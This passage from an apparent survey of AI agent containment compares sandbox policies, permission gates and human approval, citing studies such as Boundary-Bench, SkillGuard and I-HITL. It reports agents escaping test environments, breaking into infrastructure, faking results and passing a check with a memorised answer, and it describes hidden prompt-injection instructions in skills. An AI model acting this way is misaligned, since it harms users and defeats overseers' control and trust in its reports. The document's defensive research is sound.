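The number of known incidents depends heavily on who looks, because companies that haven't searched their transcripts have nothing to report. Anthropic discovered its cases only because OpenAI had disclosed one, and AISI is now auditing earlier tests for behaviour it may have missed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by major developers' agents. These include faked results and actions that users didn't want, as well as escapes from test environments. Nobody knows how many similar cases remain unreported. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

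Self-reporting also affects how organisations describe what went wrong. OpenAI emphasises previously unknown flaws in another company's software, and Anthropic emphasises that its models believed they were in a simulation. Both points are true, but they make the organisations look less careless. Affected outsiders can correct for this with their own reports only when they notice an attack, as Hugging Face did.

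The rates in these reports aren't directly comparable. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, about one in 12. AISI's count includes failed attempts, but Anthropic reported only successful break-ins. Anthropic's runs also covered many kinds of test over a longer period, while AISI's came from a single difficult exercise that deliberately allowed internet access. Neither figure measures how often agents escape containment, because these agents could do harm without breaking out of anything.

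Most of the serious incidents also involved models that had been instructed to attack computers and lacked the safeguards of released products, conditions that customers rarely face. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and harness from its products made models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. An agent repairing a test on a developer's laptop is therefore much less likely to attack its sandbox than these agents were. But its sandbox may be weaker, since local coding agents usually run beside the developer's own files and keys. Its user is also less likely to have a security team that would notice an attack.

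## What isolation costs in task success

Closing the openings that agents used in these incidents means taking away access, some of which agents need to finish their work. Ordinary coding benchmarks rarely show how much access agents need, because most let an agent do as it likes inside the test environment. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of restrictions on task success directly. In August 2026 they released Boundary-Bench, software that runs the same coding tasks under progressively stricter rules.

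### One set of tasks, three policies

Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. A fixed check determines whether each attempt passes. Each model ran in one harness: Anthropic's models in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex, xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and four others in Terminus-2. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three levels, for a total of 3,204 runs per level.

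| Level | Privileges | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Root, the Linux account with full administrator rights | No added limits | Unrestricted |
| Non-root | An ordinary user account | No added limits | Unrestricted |
| Strict | An ordinary user account that can't gain further rights | Writable only in the workspace, temporary folders and the harness's own folders | 205 approved domains |

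The strict policy draws on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Davidovich and colleagues adapted the policy's list of approved domains from the default list for the cloud version of Claude Code, and deliberately added no domains for particular tasks. The agents learned of the limits only through ordinary error messages, such as a refused connection or a read-only folder.

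Every run, even at the open level, took place in an isolated cloud sandbox, so the isolation boundary stayed the same and only the access policy changed.

### Losses across the twelve models

The strict policy reduced every model's task success rate by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and increased its running cost by 16.0% to 167.3%.

| Model | Success, open | Success, strict | Points lost | Rise in cost | Points lost on the 82 solvable tasks |
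|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | 18.3 | 21.4% | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | 18.0 | 16.0% | 12.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 54.7% | 17.6 | 46.9% | 12.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 55.8% | 17.6 | 30.8% | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 40.4% | 16.5 | 34.4% | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 63.3% | 15.7 | 23.0% | 9.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 44.2% | 15.4 | 35.8% | 10.9 |
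| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 65.2% | 12.3 | 34.8% | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 63.3% | 11.6 | 33.0% | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 67.8% | 11.2 | 18.6% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | 9.7 | 29.2% | 3.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | 7.1 | 167.3% | 2.4 |

A high score at the open level didn't guarantee a small loss under restrictions. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 both scored 79.0% there, but Terra lost 4.5 points more. A company that chooses a model from an ordinary leaderboard may therefore choose the wrong one for its own restrictions.

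Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its costs rose the most, and much of the extra spending was wasted on seven tasks that the strict policy made impossible. Its spending on those seven rose from about $1 to about $48 per round of the benchmark, while its costs on the other 82 tasks rose by 68%. An agent that could recognise and report an impossible task would have avoided most of the increase on those seven.

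The loss also depends on the harness. When Davidovich and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 in Codex, it lost 13.9 points, about twice as many as in its own harness.

### Impossible tasks and faulty checks

Across all the models, the published rates work out to 2,360 successes at the open level and 1,903 at the strict level. The 457 lost successes divide roughly as follows.

| Cause | Successes lost | Share |
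|---|---|---|
| Seven impossible tasks | 203 | 44% |
| Checks that rejected valid work | 36 | 8% |
| Other failures on solvable tasks | 218 | 48% |

Six of the seven impossible tasks required the agent to install or configure something in a system folder that the policy made read-only. The seventh required a file from Hugging Face, which wasn't on the approved list. In at least 13 runs, agents still passed the seventh task by submitting the correct number without retrieving the data, perhaps because the model had memorised it.

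The faulty checks looked for a finished program only in its usual system folder. In one task, agents had to build the database program SQLite, which the strict policy allowed only in the workspace. The original check failed every run under that policy. After Davidovich and colleagues extended the check to the workspace, 80.6% passed. The table of models uses the original checks, so it slightly overstates the losses.

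Davidovich and colleagues showed that the other 82 tasks were still solvable under the strict policy. They ran each task's reference solution, the worked answer that comes with the benchmark, under that policy, and it still worked for 50 tasks. For each of the remaining 32, they wrote a new solution that complied with it.

### The cost of losing root access

With the corrected checks, the average success rate on the 82 solvable tasks was 72.5% at the open level, 66.9% without root and 65.1% under the strict policy. Removing root lowered the rate by 5.6 points, about three quarters of the total drop of 7.4 points. Adding the file limits, network limits and further privilege limits lowered it by another 1.8 points.

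This is probably because installing software on Linux usually requires root. Of the 32 reference solutions that broke, 26 broke at least partly because of file or privilege limits, and the other six because of network limits alone.

Network limits might lower success by more than 1.8 points for an agent that keeps root, but Boundary-Bench has no level that tests this. Many solutions need both root and an unapproved website, so they already fail without root, and blocking the website doesn't add to the drop. The 1.8 points are also uncertain, because four of the 12 models did slightly better under the strict policy than when they lost only root access, probably by chance.

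The number of blocked actions is a poor guide to how much each limit reduces task success. In the strict runs with complete records, 5,250 of 5,800 blocked actions were network requests, but adding network limits reduced success only slightly. About 62% of the blocked requests went to a destination from which the agent had already been blocked in the same run. Some of these were automatic retries by package installers, so they don't necessarily reflect a decision by the model.

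### Workarounds that run out of time

The losses were concentrated on the 32 tasks whose reference solutions broke.

| | 50 tasks whose reference solution still works | 32 tasks whose reference solution breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Success, open | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Success, strict | 71.8% | 54.5% |
| Average cost under the strict policy, relative to open | 1.14 times | 2.59 times |

The two groups were about equally difficult at the open level, so the gap comes from the policy. A drop of 2.0 points on the 50 tasks could easily be due to chance.

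This gives organisations an easy way to estimate how much isolation will reduce an agent's task success before they deploy it. They can take jobs that people have already completed, repeat the steps under the proposed policy, and see which ones fail. In the repair job, the developer could run the package installer and the tests from the restricted account. If both work, the restrictions will probably have little effect on the agent's success. If the missing package needs a system library that only root can install, she can install it in advance.

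Agents rarely give up when they hit a restriction. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that timed out rose from 12.0% at the open level to 16.4% under the strict policy, and the share that finished in time with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Early stops hardly changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%. Most of the extra timeouts came from models running in Terminus-2, while models in Codex mostly failed by returning wrong solutions in time.

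Davidovich and colleagues examined two tasks more closely by having GPT-5.6 Luna attempt each one 100 times at the open level and 100 times under the strict policy. The success rate stayed at about 84% for building a compiler but fell from 90% to 29% for training an image classifier. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The researchers read all 200 strict runs and attributed almost all of the cost increase to workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

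One statistics task required RStan, a package for the programming language R, but R's main package site was unreachable in 31 of 36 strict runs. Agents tried other sites until they found the package in an approved Ubuntu repository, and all but two runs produced correct estimates. Every strict run still failed, while 88.9% of runs at the open level passed. The strict runs failed because each agent had installed RStan in a folder that only its own script was set to search, so when the check opened a new R session, R couldn't find the package.

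### Limits of Boundary-Bench

All this evidence comes from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench, with three attempts per task at each level and every model set to high reasoning effort. Many of its tasks involve installing or building software, for which root and an open network are especially useful. Isolation might reduce task success less for an agent that mostly edits existing code. Accomplish AI, the researchers' employer, paid for the experiments.

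Boundary-Bench also doesn't measure how much security the restrictions provide, so it can't show whether that security justifies the lost tasks. The strict policy could be much tighter. It lets agents read files anywhere, and its approved list includes GitHub and every address under amazonaws.com. Several of the researchers' own workarounds rely on this access to fetch copies of blocked files from GitHub or Amazon storage. An attacker could use the same services to receive stolen data, but removing them from the list would probably make agents fail more tasks.

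### A permission list that was too short

A gate that refuses individual tool calls can also reduce success. Some PORTICO runs failed because its contracts ended permissions too early, and CaMeL used 2.8 times as many tokens and completed somewhat fewer tasks. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job. Each skill has a manifest listing the permissions it needs, and SkillGuard blocks any action the manifest doesn't cover.

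With SkillGuard, the share of runs in which the agent completed its legitimate task fell from 87.1% (108 of 124) to 80.6% (100 of 124). The average hides a sharp difference between products:

| Agent | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 39 of 42 | 39 of 42 |
| Claude Code | 29 of 41 | 29 of 41 |
| Codex CLI | 40 of 41 | 32 of 41 |

The decrease on Codex is almost 20 percentage points, though Pan and colleagues call it slight. They suggest that some manifests left out permissions the agent needed. Most skill authors are likely to take less care over manifests than the researchers did. Two of the researchers wrote each manifest independently after studying a safe version of the skill, and they could run the skill to see how it worked.

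Every run included a malicious instruction hidden in the skill, so these figures don't describe ordinary work. Claude Code tended to stop after the instruction was blocked, and its average time fell from 338 to 193 seconds. Codex made a new plan, and its average time rose from 190 to 365 seconds. SkillGuard also increased token use by 24.7% on average.

Unlike Boundary-Bench, this experiment also measured some of the protection. The hidden attacks succeeded in 35.3% of runs without SkillGuard and 20.7% with it. The test automatically approved every request for a declared permission, so a careful user might have stopped more attacks. SkillGuard couldn't stop attacks that used permissions the skill legitimately needed, such as an instruction in an email skill to forward the whole inbox.

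### A gate and a sandbox that disagreed

Tasks sometimes fail because two protections don't match. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes TDGA, which puts a policy gate and a separate executor between an agent and Windows, with an operating-system sandbox underneath. In a test of 54 ordinary operations, such as reading a file or working in the project folder, the gate refused none. Adding the sandbox led to eleven refusals (20.4%).

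Five of the eleven refusals were modelling errors. Jing had predicted the sandbox's decisions with a simplified model instead of running every operation, and the model treated five read-only operations as writes. The real sandbox doesn't refuse these. Removing them leaves six refusals, or 11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2% to 22.2%.

Jing traces the remaining refusals to a mismatch between the rules for writable folders. The gate allowed writing in the workspace and a temporary area, but the sandbox allowed it only in the session's working directory. An agent could therefore pass the gate and then fail when it tried to write. The sandbox should allow writing in the temporary area if that is safe; otherwise, the gate should refuse at once so the agent can choose another folder before it starts. Builders could avoid the mismatch by generating both sets of rules from the same list.

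Jing also compares TDGA with language models whose only safeguard was an instruction to seek approval before dangerous operations. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 attempts to bypass the rules and failed to carry out one of 30 ordinary operations. TDGA let through nine of 117 attempts and refused six of 54 ordinary operations. The models and TDGA faced different sets of cases, and Jing took a majority vote over five answers from each model but only one decision from TDGA. The gap in security is too large for these differences to explain entirely, but we can't use the figures to work out how many more ordinary operations would fail for a given improvement in security.

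TDGA's figure of nine in 117, or 7.7%, also came from the simplified model. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, five of the 66 relevant ones took effect, or 7.6%. But the model had not predicted that any of those five would work, so the close agreement between the two rates is partly luck.

### Whether fewer interruptions mean more finished work

A sandbox could increase the total work an agent finishes even if it lowers the success rate of each attempt. An agent that can act freely inside a sandbox doesn't have to keep asking for permission. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that sandboxed agents in the code editor Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

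Both figures come from companies that sell these products, and they measure interruptions rather than completed tasks. Neither company says whether the sandboxed and unsandboxed agents were doing comparable work. At Cursor, about a third of requests on supported platforms used the sandbox. If users turned it on mainly for simpler jobs, those agents might have stopped less often even without it.

Cursor also says that agents working autonomously in cloud sandboxes create more than 30% of the code changes it merges into its own products. This is good evidence that sandboxed agents can do a lot of useful work, but it doesn't show whether they do more than they would without a sandbox, because there is no comparison group.

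If a strict policy lowers success from 72.5% to 65.1%, as in Boundary-Bench, an agent needs about 1.11 times as many attempts (72.5 ÷ 65.1) to complete the same number of tasks. The policy would make up for this if fewer interruptions allowed at least 11% more attempts. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because runs take longer under the strict policy and somebody has to deal with the extra failures. An agent that would otherwise spend half the afternoon waiting for an answer could easily exceed the threshold, but one whose user is always available might not.

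A company could settle the question by randomly assigning each developer's tasks to a sandboxed agent or to one that asks for permission, then counting each agent's correct changes after a week. None of these vendors reports such a trial.

### Inherent and avoidable costs

A loss in task success is inherent if the task requires exactly what the policy is meant to prevent. Suppose an organisation forbids agents to publish software, and a user asks for a release. No improvement to the sandbox will help, so the organisation has to change the policy, have a person publish the release, or accept that the agent can't finish. The losses on the seven impossible tasks in Boundary-Bench are inherent as the tasks are written, but some of the tasks' requirements are incidental. For example, an organisation that only needs a working program could often let the agent install it somewhere other than a system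 folder.

Builders can reduce or remove most of the other costs.

| Cause of failure | Where it appeared | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't understand the refusal | Cursor | Explain which limit caused it and how to ask for access |
| A tool is missing | Boundary-Bench | Install common tools before the agent starts |
| The permission list is incomplete | SkillGuard | Test it on ordinary jobs and let the agent request additions |
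| Two sets of rules disagree | TDGA | Generate both from one list |
| A check looks in the wrong place | Boundary-Bench | Accept valid results in any permitted folder |

Cursor's experience is the best example of an avoidable loss in task success. Its agents would repeatedly retry a blocked command without asking for the access it needed. Cursor changed the harness to show the agent which restriction had blocked the command and, in some cases, recommend asking for more access. Haugland says that scores on the company's internal benchmark then improved significantly, but doesn't say by how much. The agents in Boundary-Bench received no such explanations, so agents in a product that provides them might lose less task success than those in the benchmark did.

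Missing tools are harder to detect, because the only sign is often slightly worse output, which developers may blame on the model. Cursor says a full development environment matters more than anything else for the quality of its cloud agents' work. A team can set up the environment once and reuse it, but this takes effort, and nobody can foresee every package an agent will need, so missing tools will still hurt some results.

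### Why a stronger boundary need not lower success

Moving an agent from a container to a microVM needn't take away anything it uses, because a microVM runs real Linux. But narrowing the access policy always causes some requests that used to succeed to fail, and if the task depended on one of them, the agent has to find another way.

A stronger boundary takes longer to start and uses more memory. It can also make a task fail indirectly, for example when gVisor's slower file operations use up the time limit. Every loss in task success that Davidovich and colleagues measured came from the policy. They didn't vary the boundary, so their results can't show how often a stronger one makes tasks fail.

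A stronger boundary can make it acceptable to give an agent more permissions. In an ordinary container, an agent with root has more ways to attack the host's kernel, so removing root is a sensible precaution. In a disposable virtual machine with no secrets or shared folders, root gives the agent control of only the guest. A builder could let the agent install packages and write to system folders there, which might recover many of the 5.6 points that Boundary-Bench's agents lost without root. This could also make the six tasks that needed system folders possible.

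The network limits would have to stay, since the agents in the recent incidents did most of their harm over the network. The proxy that enforces them would have to move outside the virtual machine, so that the agent could keep root without being able to change its network access. Boundary-Bench's proxy runs inside the sandbox, where an agent with root could switch it off. Boundary-Bench also has no level that combines root with a restricted network. Adding one would test this setup and show how many tasks agents fail because of network limits alone.

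## Whether human approval adds protection

A person supervising an agent can allow or refuse a proposed action through an approval prompt, take over a shared session while the agent works, or review the results afterwards and undo what she doesn't want. Takeover protects her only while she is watching, and review helps only with actions she can undo. An approval prompt can stop an irreversible action even if she was busy with something else when the agent proposed it.

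### Judgement and fatigue

The main argument for approval is that a person knows things that no rule contains. The developer in the repair job may remember that an old settings file holds the only copy of a password, so she can refuse a deletion that the access policy allows. Some evidence suggests that this kind of judgement works. In AISI's July incident, an open-source maintainer stopped an agent's malicious code by refusing to accept it. Approval also makes somebody accountable by recording who allowed the action.

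The usual objection to human approval is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal the more often it appears without consequence. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposal over one's own judgement, has a similar effect, since an agent that has been right fifty times seems likely to be right again. Many prompts are also too technical for the person who receives them. Haugland adds that approval fatigue gets worse when engineers run several agents at once and must switch between their prompts.

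Too many approval prompts can leave users with less protection than a few would. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how frustrated users of OpenAI's Codex switch to a mode with no sandbox or write rules that let large classes of commands run outside it.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

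The approval rate alone is weak evidence that users are inattentive, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of the proposed commands if 97% were harmless. The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because people can reject a plan for being clumsy or incomplete, while a routine command gives them few reasons to object.

Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts and Cursor's of 40% fewer stops suggest that sandboxes reduce how often agents interrupt people for approval. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Instead, a separate agent called Auto-review, which receives the proposed action and the user's request, approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the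 refusals and asked the user about the other three.

A person who receives three questions instead of 720 can give each one more thought, but Trębacz and colleagues don't report whether people do. The reviewing agent also makes mistakes. It refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task, but missed the rest. It approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, so it rarely blocks requests that staff would allow. But this agreement isn't evidence of good judgement if the staff were approving by reflex.

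### A test with planted commands

The most direct evidence about people comes from an experiment in which Anthropic, through a research vendor, paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless, and the vendor recorded whether each tester did.

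The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Even early in a session, testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps many didn't understand the command, or didn't care what happened to a test environment. A developer protecting her own files might do better, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

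Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that were as serious as damaging a production system, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because it covers only flagged sessions, a model graded the harm, and users may have kept manual approval for their riskier work.

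Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and other evidence, such as Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode, is less favorable. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Some of those actions were included because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch what the classifier lets through. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse for someone who checks every action carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For everyone else, it has largely stopped relying on human approval of each action. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, with manual approval as a fallback after repeated blocks.

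### The OpenClaw study

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) report a benefit from what they call a human-in-the-loop layer. They ran 47 attack scenarios against OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, with six models, and counted how many attacks the agent or its defences blocked.

| Model | Blocked without the layer | Blocked with the layer | Extra attacks blocked |
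|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 |

The percentages imply that 156 attacks got past the models without the layer. The layer stopped 18 of them, or about 12%. The choice of model mattered far more. Claude without the layer blocked more attacks than any other model did with it.

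Despite its name, the layer consists largely of automated checks. It compares each proposed action with a list of safe commands and a library of risky patterns, assesses its apparent intent, and checks whether it would leave the sandbox. It then allows low-risk actions, refuses critical ones by default and holds the rest for a person, refusing them if nobody answers in time. Shan and colleagues leave tests with human operators to future work, and they don't separate the attacks that the rules refused from those that would have waited for an answer. Their results therefore show how often the rules flagged an attack, but not whether a person would then have refused it. Anthropic's testers give little reason to be confident that a person would.

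The layer also checks each action separately, so it can miss an attack spread over several harmless-looking steps. A person answering one prompt at a time has the same difficulty.

### What a sound approval requires

Approval adds protection only if the person can see what the action will actually do. Most prompts show a command, which may reveal little about its effects. When the developer in the repair job approves a package installation, she sees the package's name but not what its set-up script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, the user had allowed the agent to take actions without asking.

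The approval also has to cover only the action the user saw. According to OpenAI, a Codex user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The second option saves time, but the user hasn't seen the later actions and may not want all of them. Standing rules go further. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad.

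Automated reviewers can misjudge what an approval covers too. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as approval. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Finally, the approval has to expire, as PORTICO's permissions do. Even a recent approval can become outdated if the file or web page changes before the agent acts. Deployed approval systems have failed to meet these requirements, and some let an agent raise its own limits without the required human consent.

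### Proving that a person approved

Even a careful reviewer adds no protection if the agent can give approval in her place. In *I-HITL* (short for "inalienable human-in-the-loop"), Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) ask how a service such as a bank or a code host can know that a person saw and approved a message when the agent may control the computer she is using. In a stronger version of the problem, the person wants the agent to approve for her, perhaps out of laziness or so that she can blame it later.

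Their model makes four main assumptions:

- The service is honest and carries out exactly the action that the person approved.
- The agent has full control of the person's computer, including what it displays and what it sends.
- The agent can't physically press a button or present a fingerprint.
- The person and the service share no secret at the start.

A good protocol must have two properties. Completeness means that the service accepts a genuine approval. Approval-binding means that if the service accepts a proof π for a message m, then the person was shown m and approved it.

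Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can have both properties if the person can reach the service only through the compromised computer. The agent sees everything she would see and can send anything she could send, so it can work out what her approval would look like and send that to the service even if she refuses.

So the person needs a trusted device that the agent doesn't control, such as a phone. The device also needs a protected link to her and another to the service. A link counts as protected if the device can receive something that the agent can't read or send something that the agent can't forge on the service's side, with the mirror image of this on the person's side. In outline, the protocol then works like this:

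1. During enrolment, the device creates a secret signing key and keeps it. It sends the service a matching verification key, vk, with evidence from the device's manufacturer or software maker that the secret key belongs to a genuine device.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the service sends the exact message m to the device by way of the computer.
3. The device displays m, and the person approves it with a button or a fingerprint.
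4. The device signs m, and the computer passes the signature π back to the service.
5. The service acts only if Verify(vk, m, π) = 1, which means that the signature matches both the device and the message.

The compromised computer can delay or block these messages. But if it changes m before it reaches the device, the person sees the changed version, and if it changes m after the device signs it, the signature no longer matches.

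Many familiar security methods don't meet this standard. A code sent by email or text message proves only that somebody has the code. A security key with a button but no screen proves that somebody pressed the button, but not what they thought they were approving. Some cryptocurrency hardware wallets have a suitable screen and button, but an owner who can copy the signing key can give it to the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues call a design that is safe only if the owner is honest "weak" I-HITL. The strong form requires a key that even its owner can't extract.

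Countersign, a prototype of the strong form, is an app for Android and iPhone. It depends on the phone's operating system being sound. On an iPhone, the service can't confirm this, and the evidence from enrolment isn't updated if someone compromises the phone later. Services would also have to adopt the protocol. A code host could use it to protect a push to an important branch, but somebody would have to put the files on a developer's laptop behind a separate, isolated service before the protocol could protect them.

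Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly do not address whether the person understands the message or approves it without reading it. If Anthropic's testers had used Countersign, most would presumably have produced valid signatures for a dangerous command. The strong form would at least have prevented them from claiming afterwards that the agent had approved the command.

### Work that a person can undo

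Another response to approval fatigue is to let the agent act first and ask the person to judge the result, which requires a reliable way to undo the agent's work. Zhong and colleagues' 290 public reports, which cover 13 harnesses and date from February 2024 to March 2026, suggest that many users don't have one. Among the cases of actual or demonstrated harm in which the outcome was known, 40% involved a permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Public reports show what goes wrong but exaggerate how often, since few people write about an agent that worked properly or an approval prompt that prevented harm.

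YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues designed in response, sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS copies it to a separate store and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent from the agent's view. A journal records each change, so at the end the user can see a list of what the agent added, altered, renamed and deleted. The agent can't commit these changes to the real files, so the user decides whether to commit or discard them.

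YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. If the set-up script in the repair job altered the developer's shell start-up file, the agent could notice, return to the previous snapshot and try a different package without interrupting her.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so only the user's final review could catch them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed fewer answers from the user. The user makes one larger decision instead of many small ones, and she can base it on what happened to her files instead of guessing from a command. She still has to read the list of changes, which may be long after a long session.

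DeltaBox's fast checkpoints can also undo an agent's work. *DeltaBox* (2026) presents them mainly as a way to speed up training and search, in which an agent tries several continuations from the same point. They save the memory of running programs as well as files, so after a rollback the agent's programs can resume from the saved state. A builder could also use them for safety by saving a checkpoint before each risky command, but someone or something would still have to notice that the command had gone wrong.

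A transactional sandbox, such as the one in Rashidi's review, reverses a group of actions as a whole, so either all of the group's changes take effect or none do, as in a database transaction. This is useful when an installation fails halfway through, because undoing only the last command could leave the project in a state that never worked.

### What rollback cannot reach

All these systems restore only what they control, which is the state of the sandbox. A checkpoint saves that state, and a rollback restores it. If the agent has sent an email since the checkpoint, the rollback leaves that email in the recipient's inbox. If the rollback also erases the agent's record of sending it, the agent may send it again.

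Leaked data is even harder to recover, because whoever received it can make more copies. The developer can only make the data less useful or limit the damage.

| What the agent did | Effect of rolling back the sandbox | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a project file | Restores the file | Nothing more is needed |
| Pushed a bad fix | None on the code host | Revert it, though colleagues may have copied it |
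| Sent a wrong email | None on the recipient | Send a correction |
| Leaked a private key | None on the attacker | Replace the key and check how it was used |
| Leaked customer records | None on the attacker | Warn the people affected |

A sandbox could instead hold outgoing messages until the user has reviewed them, as YoloFS does with file changes. This would work for an email at the end of a job, but not for a request to a package registry, because the agent needs the reply before it can continue. Such requests can't safely skip review either, because they can carry stolen data in their addresses.

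Zhong and colleagues make a similar exception for reading. YoloFS lets the agent change files without approval, but by default it prompts the user before the agent opens anything in their home directory, because no file system can undo the reading of a secret. In the repair job, the developer would get a prompt if the set-up script tried to read her keys, and the prompt would name the file rather than the command. She might get another before the push. Asking her to decide on two actions she can't undo is more reasonable than asking her to approve every command.
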